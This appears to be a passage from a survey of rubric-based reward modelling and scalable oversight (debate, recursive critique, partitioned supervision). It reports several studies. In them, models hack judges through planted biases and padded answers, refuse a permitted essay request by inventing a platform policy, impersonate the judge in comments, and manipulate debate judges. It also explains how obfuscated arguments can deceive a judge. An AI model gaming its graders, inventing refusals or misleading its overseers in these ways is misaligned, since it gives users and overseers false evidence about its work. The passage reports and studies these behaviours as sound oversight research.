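The checklist helped with the weaker judge and made little difference with the stronger one, as expected from the noise argument. The weaker judge accepted only 48% of the responses that the program marked fully correct, but recognised 87% of the individual requirements that the program marked as met.

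The quality of the checklist also mattered. With the weaker judge, 200 steps of training brought the model to 75.1% when the untrained model had written the checklists, 82.4% when DeepSeek-R1 had, and 85.9% when the checklists were the true requirements. Training with the program as the checker brought it to 87.2%.

Because a program could check every requirement, the experiment shows how closely a checklist can imitate an automatic checker. It leaves open whether a checklist can capture the quality of medical advice or an essay.

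### When the errors do not cancel

The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent. Dash and colleagues call this assumption idealised. A confident tone, for instance, might make a judge lenient about every criterion at once. If the correlation between any two verdicts on an answer is $\rho$ and each verdict has variance $v$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{v}{K}\bigl(1 + (K-1)\rho\bigr)$$

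With $v = 0.16$ and $\rho = 0.3$, ten criteria give a standard deviation of about 0.24 instead of 0.13. Adding more criteria hardly helps, because the standard deviation never falls below about 0.22.

A model in training can also learn to exploit the judge's errors. Suppose the model that meets only 60% of the criteria learns to word its answers so that the judge accepts unmet criteria as often as met ones. Its expected score rises to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.80, which is higher than the 0.74 of the honest answer that meets 90%. Adding criteria then makes the wrong ranking more likely.

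In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such an error. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on rubric scores plus a bonus for any answer with an irrelevant feature. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular layout. They tested each one on instruction-following and medical prompts.

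In six of the eight settings, the model learned to exploit the feature, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to start doing so sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, perhaps because training then reinforced the feature along with the good answers. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

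The results show that a rubric does not keep a model from learning a judge's bias. They do not measure how large such biases are in ordinary judges, because the experimenters chose the size of the bonus.

Shared error is most extreme when a model judges its own work. When Dash and colleagues tried this, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, which is consistent with the judge having learned to answer yes to nearly everything. A version with several safeguards, including extra training on correctly labelled verdicts, reached 77.0% after 100 steps.

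### A test with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how much of a model's rising score came from ordinary judging errors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three newer models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as reference judges, grading the same answers against the same rubrics without influencing training.

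Before training, the weak judge agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 83% of verdicts in medicine and 76% in science. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the weighted share that all three reference judges rejected. If the training judge newly credited 100 equally weighted criteria and the reference judges unanimously rejected 39 of them, the share would be 39%. Because this figure covers only new credits, it tracks what the model is learning at that point in training.

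With the weak judge, the share of wrong new credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers trained larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, against the weak judge, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

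HealthBench scores, which another model assigned using the doctors' criteria, show the same pattern. When the model was trained with the weak judge, its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the weak judge's own scores kept rising. When it was trained with the strong judge, its HealthBench score ended at 0.316.

The researchers also had a model sort more than 53,000 cases where the judge wrongly gave credit by the cause of the error. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by naming one of two required items. In 35%, the judge treated something unstated as stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the exact one.

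Splitting checklist criteria more finely might prevent some errors caused by criteria that bundle several requirements, but it would do little about other errors. The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, yet the causes of their errors occurred in nearly the same proportions. Averaging the verdicts of judges that share weaknesses in this way will not fully correct their errors.

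### Higher scores for worse answers

A strong judge greatly reduced the errors in applying the rubric, but training still went wrong because of the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues had the reference judges compare answers to 500 prompts from the medical model trained with the strong judge and from the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

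The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded an answer for including something. A model sorted nearly 13,000 criteria by what they required. Those that required a fact, a disclaimer or a feature of style carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that required an answer to be free of errors or other unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing every way a medical answer could mislead is much harder than listing what a good one should mention.

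During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The weights strongly favored this trade. The gain added 0.902 × 14.9, or about 13.4 points of reward, while failing every "avoid this" criterion would have removed only 0.086 × 51.6, or about 4.4 points.

The easiest criteria to meet were often the least informative. When a rubric asked for a safety disclaimer, the rate at which the model supplied one rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest increase of any category. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

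Longer answers also contained more false claims. When the model met more of the "include this" criteria on a given prompt, its answer tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of its claims that were false hardly changed. The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly by making more claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with a more balanced rubric to test this explanation.

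In 2018, DeepMind researchers warned against leaving any aspect of an output unassessed. A gap in a rubric, like a gap in a test suite, can let a fault through, but the judge applying the rubric could have noticed the fault if asked to check for it.

Some of the 15% to 21% may be the reference judges' mistakes. Those judges were also models, and no person compared the two sets of answers. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, the reference judges matched the experts well, scoring 79 to 81 out of 100. But the strong training judge scored 80, so the reference judges are not clearly more reliable when they disagree with it.

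When judging without a rubric, the judges also had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several mistakes. These instructions would have counted against the trained model. On HealthBench, where "avoid this" criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, the same model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The smaller drop fits the explanation based on weights, though the two sets differ in other ways.

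### Using one overall verdict instead

If the items on a checklist distort the judgement, a developer could drop the checklist and use a language model as the reward model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested judges that rate a whole response from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If a judge gives a 60% probability to a rating of 8 and 40% to a rating of 6, the reward is 7.2.

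The researchers treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its ratings. Some judges reasoned before giving a rating, and others rated immediately. The researchers then trained three models against these judges and had GPT-OSS-120B rate the results.

Every model trained against a judge that gave its rating immediately ended up hacking that judge. The training judge's ratings rose towards the maximum, while the ratings GPT-OSS-120B gave the same models fell. Using a larger training judge delayed this fall but did not prevent it.

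Models trained against the judges that reasoned first learned to fool both those judges and GPT-OSS-120B, whose high ratings made the reasoning judges seem far better than the judges that didn't reason first. When a user asked for a short essay on personal habits worth changing, one model refused and claimed a platform policy forbade writing essays. It then marked the response as finished, praised its own refusal, and made up a policy that banned the exact request. The researchers found this strategy in all of the roughly 100 responses they inspected.

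The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6% for creative writing on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model judge compares responses with those of a baseline model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2%. Rewriting the instructions for GPT-OSS-120B to warn about the strategy did not stop it from working.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses was a poor guide to how it would perform in training. The best judge that rated without reasoning first had an agreement score of 87.8 with GPT-OSS-120B, where 100 is perfect, while a smaller judge that reasoned first scored 85.9. Yet only training with the higher-scoring judge led to a fall in GPT-OSS-120B's ratings.

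Liu and colleagues also gave a rubric for each prompt to a judge that rated responses immediately. Its agreement score rose to 89.7, but the models still hacked the judge. This is only indirect evidence about decomposition, because the judge used the rubric to guide one overall rating instead of giving a separate verdict on each criterion.

According to Dash and colleagues, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses trained judges to decide whether mathematical objects are equivalent. That task is easier, but the method relies on known answers, which essays and medical advice do not have.

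### Changing the criteria during training

One way to make a rubric harder to exploit is to keep changing which criteria count. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All attempts at the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is missing, while an answer that is good in many ways still scores well.

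They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to new prompts. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising and reached 72%. Answers late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

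The table shows the stronger judge's average scores for the largest models between steps 400 and 600.

| Criteria removed | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

The largest gain was three points in medicine and seven in science. In medicine, where the researchers tried more settings, removing 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than removing none, perhaps because the rest no longer covered every aspect of a good answer.

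Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the largest model lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. In medicine, the best scores during training were similar, at 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with half the criteria removed. A developer who stopped training at the right moment would get most of the benefit without dropout, but would need a trustworthy judge to recognise that moment.

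Criteria that repeat one another weaken the method. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and still rewards the same trick. Removing similar criteria together raises the chance that both disappear to 50%, and Yang and colleagues found that this improved results further in both subjects and at every model size.

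They also tested the opposite approach, an existing method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers to the same prompt differ most. It scored 27.0% in medicine, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. The criteria it weights more heavily may be the ones the model is learning to exploit.

### Knowing when to stop

Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to estimate the best point to stop training without a stronger judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. When the difference stops shrinking, the model is no longer learning much from training.

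In all four main runs, this measure closely tracked the reference judges' score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judge, however, the training score was still rising at or near the end. The measure can show that a model has stopped learning to satisfy the rubric, but it compares the model only with answers written for that rubric. It would not have detected that those answers were too long or contained more false claims.

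Wang and colleagues instead built an AI agent that searches training logs for signs of hacking. It compares early and late answers, looks for a feature that has become common among high-scoring answers, and narrows down when that feature began to spread. The best version found the hacking in all six runs where it occurred and estimated the starting step with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that checked one step at a time missed three of the six. Each run had only one planted bias, which made the search easier than it would be in ordinary training.

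### Using programs for some of the criteria

Even when no program can judge a whole answer, a program may be able to check parts of it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time shown on a clock, a language model extracts that value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model never sees the correct value, so it cannot copy that value by mistake. A model judges only the criteria that need interpretation.

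The method also separates essential criteria from additional ones. An answer that fails any essential criterion gets zero reward, so the model cannot make up for a wrong answer with good formatting. This removes much of the undeserved partial credit, but one mistaken verdict on an essential criterion can also reduce a good answer's reward to zero, as happened with strict step-by-step checking of proofs.

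The method's average score across 15 benchmarks was 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points higher than ordinary RLVR's with three different training sets. The largest gain raised the average from 76.4 to 78.1. Most of the benchmark questions had checkable answers, so the gains are little evidence of how well the method works for essays or advice.

Another option is to add criteria as new faults appear. Chen and colleagues describe DR Tulu, a system that writes research reports and, during training, keeps generating criteria against the tricks it detects. This supplies the missing "avoid this" criteria, but only for faults that a person or a system has already detected.

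### What splitting a judgement adds and loses

Splitting a judgement into criteria makes it easier to see what went wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues could trace a rising score to particular criteria, and Yang and colleagues could tell that dropout helped most where answers had to account for a patient's circumstances. On those answers, the stronger judge's pass rate rose from 31.3% to 44.0% when half the criteria were dropped at each step. An overall rating doesn't give this detail, and Liu and colleagues found the invented policies by reading the responses.

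A judge with a checklist may ignore whatever is not on it. Dash and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for two science fiction books and a particular closing phrase. A response that names *1984* and *Brave New World* may satisfy every requirement that the program checks, but a judge looking at the whole response might object that these books are closer to political fiction. The researchers had to count this objection as an error because their program did not consider genre. In ordinary use, a user might want the judge to notice the problem.

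A poor checklist can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing the better of two responses from 55.6% to 42.9%. They also describe evidence that criteria interfere with one another. A weighted sum treats criteria as independent, but some matter only if others are met. For example, clear advice about a dose is useless if the drug is wrong.

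They also cite a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some possible standard of quality that the resulting scores don't correlate with at all. This is a worst case, so a careful rubric for a familiar task may still work, but no single list can work for every task.

The evidence favours rubrics most clearly when the judge is weak, the criteria are specific and someone can say in advance what a good answer requires. Dash and colleagues directly compared a checklist with a single verdict and found almost no difference when the judge was stronger. A developer can also train on a rubric and regularly have people or strong models compare the answers without it. In the Scale AI experiment, that comparison revealed a decline that did not show up in the rubric scores. This check works only if those judges can recognise the better answer.

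## Can debate or recursive review check work that experts misjudge?

Nobody yet knows whether debate or recursive review can check work that experts misjudge. Debate has helped people and weaker models catch mistakes that they missed on their own, but the researchers who ran those experiments already knew the right answers. When experts misjudge the work, a long argument can still contain a mistake that neither debater can find, and the verdicts on its parts may all rest on the same false assumption.

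### Narrowing a dispute to one point

Unlike a rubric, debate doesn't need a list of criteria written in advance, because the opponent decides what to attack after seeing the work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how this could work when one model submits a large change to a program and another reviews it:

1. The reviewer says that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
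2. The author traces the function step by step and defends the value.
3. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, where the function calls a software library.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

The judge now just has to look up a version number. But the result is evidence about the whole change only if the reviewer would have caught a more serious fault.

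*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also aims to find the crux of a disagreement, so that a weaker judge can check that point instead of the whole output.

In recursive review, one critic reviews an answer, another reviews the critique, and a person may judge only the last critique. Someone who can't assess a medical study may still be able to tell whether a critic has misquoted it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that recursive review helped human judges. It suggests that people are better at comparing two things than at rating one, and that later critiques shift attention from details to general principles. That shift could also make judges miss an error in a detail.

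### An early test with film reviews

Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge a claim when each of them saw only one piece of the argument for it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, even if it was false. Another expert added quotations that counted against the claim.

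Each judge rated how likely a single step was to be valid, and a claim passed only if every step passed. The experiment produced 2,722 judgements.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a tree of subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

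These figures are a best case, because Ought chose the best-performing rule for combining the ratings after seeing the data. Under another reasonable rule, the judges of the full trees accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. The experiment also could not show whether the full trees worked better than quotations alone.

In eight of those nine false positives, the judges overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that he was glad it was spreading. But he was pleased by its artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The opposing expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations from the review.

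Judges also made the opposite mistake, rejecting true claims when no short quotation could support them. For example, a review might convey that a film was good through two paragraphs of description, without stating it in any one sentence.

### Mistakes that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano describe a harder problem, known as the obfuscated-arguments problem, in *Debate update* (2020). They ran debates in which people argued about physics questions before judges who knew little physics. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, even though neither could find the faulty step.

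A simple version uses only logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false statement F. The debater chooses another statement, A, that has a 50% chance of being true and that nobody present can settle, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of the claims "A is true" and "A implies F" is false. F is false, so if A is true, it does not imply F. The honest debater knows that there is a mistake but can only guess which claim is wrong.

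The dishonest debater can split each claim again, making four claims of which only one is false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, still with only one false. A judge who checks 20 of them at random has about a 2% chance of finding the false one.

The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because an honest argument may also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can claim that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Nearly every step that the judge checks will be correct, whether or not the argument contains a mistake. The honest debater would therefore need to do far more work than the liar, although Irving and colleagues had hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one.

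Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must be either short enough to search or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believe many important decisions don't have arguments like this.

Debate may fail partly because experts often rely on experience. A physicist who has seen hundreds of similar problems may recognise the right approach to a new one without being able to justify each step to a layperson. If a model also learns by recognising patterns, it may reach the right answer but have no short argument that the judge could follow. Iterated amplification has the same problem, because breaking a question into smaller ones may produce some that the model can't answer.

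The evidence for how often this happens comes mostly from worked examples from human debates. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the faults.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve this problem by no longer requiring the opponent to find the mistake. In their protocol, prover-estimator debate, a prover called Alice defends an answer and an estimator called Bob assigns probabilities:

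1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob estimates the probability that it is right.
2. Alice splits her claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including the chance that several are wrong together.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim to debate further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge.

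Alice earns points for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's error, and the points depend on the size of that error. Suppose her argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that one is false and give each a 10% chance of being the false one. Alice will probably choose a true subclaim, which Bob rated 90% likely to be true, so his error is only ten percentage points. If she hides the mistake in the same way again, his next error is about one percentage point. She therefore gains very little from a mistake that nobody can find.

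If all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, she can say that 90% is too low and defend any of the subclaims to the end. Rewards are larger in later rounds, so her gain when the human judge confirms her claim outweighs any earlier loss.

Bob can still defeat some correct arguments by casting a little doubt on every part. The protocol therefore guarantees a reward for honesty only if the argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, however the errors are related. The argument is $\rho$-stable if

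$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so $\rho$ is 4.

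A proof with 100 essential steps is much less stable, with a $\rho$ of 100. If one randomly chosen step is wrong, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the proof certainly fails.

The main theorem guarantees Alice an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in a debate of depth $d$, whatever Bob does, if she has a stable argument and can correctly answer every question in it. It also shows that if Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward low without using vastly more computation than she does.

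These guarantees can become weak or require a lot of computation. With a depth of 3, the minimum reward for an honest Alice is 1/256 when $\rho$ is 4, but 1/100,000,000 when $\rho$ is 100. Bob's computation also grows with a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for the ten in the example above.

If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects even a correct answer, which is safe but less useful. The theorem also assumes that the final human judgement is right, and the researchers' conclusion about training assumes that the models learn to play the game nearly optimally. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

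### Training models to play the game

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models in prover-estimator debate. The models debated which answer was correct in QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Stronger models replaced the human judge at the end of each debate.

The prover and estimator began as copies of the same 1-billion-parameter model. After each round of debates, the researchers trained the estimator to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's verdicts. They trained the prover every fifth round, using GRPO, to find subclaims that the estimator had misjudged.

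Neither model learned what the theory requires. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better.

A transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model helps explain why. The prover's subclaims drifted from the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator had the passage but still gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, so its answers contained almost no information for the prover to exploit.

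Guan and Hou argue that the problem is partly structural, because a game can reward honesty at its equilibrium without giving models a way to learn that equilibrium. Their experiment can't separate this explanation from the models' lack of ability. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. The researchers also did not plant any obfuscated arguments. The study shows that the theorem's conditions can fail in practice, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a capable prover and a well-calibrated estimator meet those conditions.

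### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Simpler forms of debate have produced better results. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had strong models answer programming and logic problems, and asked weaker models to judge whether each answer was correct. In one condition, the judge saw only the strong model's defense of its answer. In the other, a second copy of the strong model also examined the answer and said whether it agreed.

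The table shows the change in macro-F1, a score that weights performance on correct and incorrect answers equally. It also shows how often the judges did their own checking when they reached the right verdict.

| Debating model and judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
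| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic recognised wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked what the critic said. In all five pairs, the debating model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to help.

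One success came from a problem about building a tree, a branching structure of connected points. A point's subtree is that point and everything below it, and the program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The program rejected totals smaller than the number of points, $n$, but the smallest possible total is $2n-1$. For three points, the minimum is 5, reached when one point has the other two directly below it (3 + 1 + 1), yet the program would try to build a tree with a total of 3.

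The judge accepted the program after running through the supplied examples without the critic. With the critic's help, it only had to check one piece of arithmetic rather than judge the whole program. It worked out the minimum for itself, tested the impossible case and rejected the program.

Finding the right small point to dispute helps only if the judge checks it. In one failed case, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong result for an input of zero. The judge replied with a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, but the program contained no such rule.

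Longer debates didn't help these judges. For the three successful pairs, a single critique led to the same verdict as a full exchange in 94% to 99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues warn that one pair's gain shrank under a simpler prompt. In pilot debates about mathematics, models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps, so exposing a bad step did not show that the answer was wrong.

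*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which reports these experiments, hypothesizes that debate could help in the same way on fuzzier tasks.

### Training against a critic

A judge that performs well on finished answers may do worse once a model is trained on its verdicts, as happened with rubrics. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate under these conditions at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model learned both to write solutions and to argue that a solution written by another copy of itself was wrong.

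The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy without the critic fell after its peak, while accuracy with the critic stayed high, so the choice of when to stop training mattered less.

When trained without a critic, the model learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. It did not learn to do this when trained with a critic.

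But the critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials it wrote very long critiques and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Such a limit could also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. In a post about the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth, since developers would keep only the model's first answer. They concede that this critic relied too much on capital letters and talk of "catastrophic" flaws.

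Extra rounds, in which the first model could reply to the critic, improved both the judge's verdicts and the model's accuracy when the researchers made the judge very weak by stopping it from reasoning at length. Early trials with the ordinary judge showed no benefit.

These successes involve one critique or a short exchange about an answer that a program can check. None involves the deep chains of subclaims in which obfuscated arguments arise. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks without checkable answers.

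### Specialists who rule out answers

The judgement can also be divided by field of expertise. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) is about questions that no single expert can answer. A cardiologist may not know what illness a patient has but can say that it is not a heart disease. The researchers call this a complementary label, meaning an answer that is definitely wrong.

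Many such labels can reveal how accurate a model is. Suppose each question has $K$ possible answers and the specialist rules out one of the wrong ones at random. Let $w$ be the share of questions on which the model avoids the answer that the specialist ruled out. A correct model answer always avoids it, and a wrong one matches it with probability $1/(K-1)$, so

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (K-1)(1-w)$$

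If there are five possible answers and the model avoids the excluded one 95% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.05, or 80%. Each label carries less information than a full answer, so an equally precise estimate here takes almost five times as many labels.

Yin and colleagues report that these estimates also worked as a training signal to improve systems of AI agents. However, the estimates depend on the excluded answers being chosen at random. Suppose a model often confuses heart and lung diseases, but the only available specialist is a dermatologist. The model may never suggest a skin disease when the dermatologist has ruled one out, so it would appear 100% accurate.

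The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers and specialists who are reliable in their own fields. It can estimate how often a model is right without identifying which answers are right. It would be hard to apply to a research report, whose conclusion may depend on combining knowledge from several fields.

### Judging safety research

Bowkis and colleagues examine the use of AI agents to research whether a more advanced model is safe, where these conditions are particularly hard to meet. In other areas of science, later experiments often correct bad judgements, but here a developer might deploy a dangerous model because of a mistaken assessment before any experiment could correct it.

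Their first objection to decomposition is that some of the parts still require judgement. Suppose reviewers have to decide whether a new model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues its own aims. One part of that question may be how much they can learn about it from an experiment on another model that was built to behave badly. Experts could disagree about this or share the same mistaken view. The 2018 proposals, however, assume that a person can answer each of the smallest questions clearly and correctly.

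Bowkis and colleagues reply that decomposition can still be useful if people judge each part more reliably than the whole. Its usefulness also depends on the number of parts. Suppose a reviewer misjudges the whole assessment 40% of the time but any single part only 10% of the time. If the reviewer must get every part right and mistakes are independent, the review will fail 27% of the time with three parts and 65% of the time with ten. Debate could reduce this problem by having the reviewer settle only the disputed part, provided the debaters can find it.

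They also object that different pieces of evidence can share a weakness. AI research agents may have the same training data and habits, reviewers may have the same biases, and papers may use the same methods. A numerical example of ten papers that share one hidden assumption shows how much this can matter.

Suppose that, before anyone reads the papers, there is a 20% chance that the new model is scheming. Each paper runs a test that gives a reassuring result 80% of the time if the model is not scheming and 40% of the time if it is. A reassuring result is therefore twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, ten such results are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely if the model is not scheming, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%.

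Now suppose that all ten tests depend on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model passes each test as often as a safe one, 80% of the time. The strength of the combined evidence is then

$$\frac{P(\text{ten reassuring results}\mid\text{not scheming})}{P(\text{ten reassuring results}\mid\text{scheming})} = \frac{0.8^{10}}{0.9 \times 0.4^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.8^{10}} \approx 9.9$$

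The chance of scheming is now about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times the estimate of the reviewer who treated the papers as independent. More papers of the same kind would barely help, because the ratio can never exceed 10. A study that tested the shared assumption could help much more.

Prover-estimator debate allows for related errors, but its stability condition assumes the worst case. In the drug example, where $\rho$ is 4, a 10% chance of error in each study guarantees only that the conclusion is wrong at most 40% of the time. Adding studies with the same two-thirds majority does not improve that guarantee. A reviewer who wants a more precise answer has to know how the errors are related.

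Bowkis and colleagues suggest mapping these relationships with methods from safety engineering, but some of the relationships will be unknown. An AI agent could instead select a few key papers for people to read, though people would then have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent produce a small number of new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would measure how much of the original findings the new studies preserved.

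### What debate has done for non-experts

To test whether decomposition helps, researchers need tasks that are hard for the judge but have answers that someone else knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts questions that experts can answer, or asking them to assess completed research that is too recent for the models to have learned about.

In an experiment of the first kind, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*) asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the opposing statements, taking three short turns each.

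Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When judges instead questioned a single model that argued for one statement, their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but the judges were still far from reliable, since guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

Combining several people's choices after they had read the debate helped more. When the researchers weighted votes by each person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another barely changed their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

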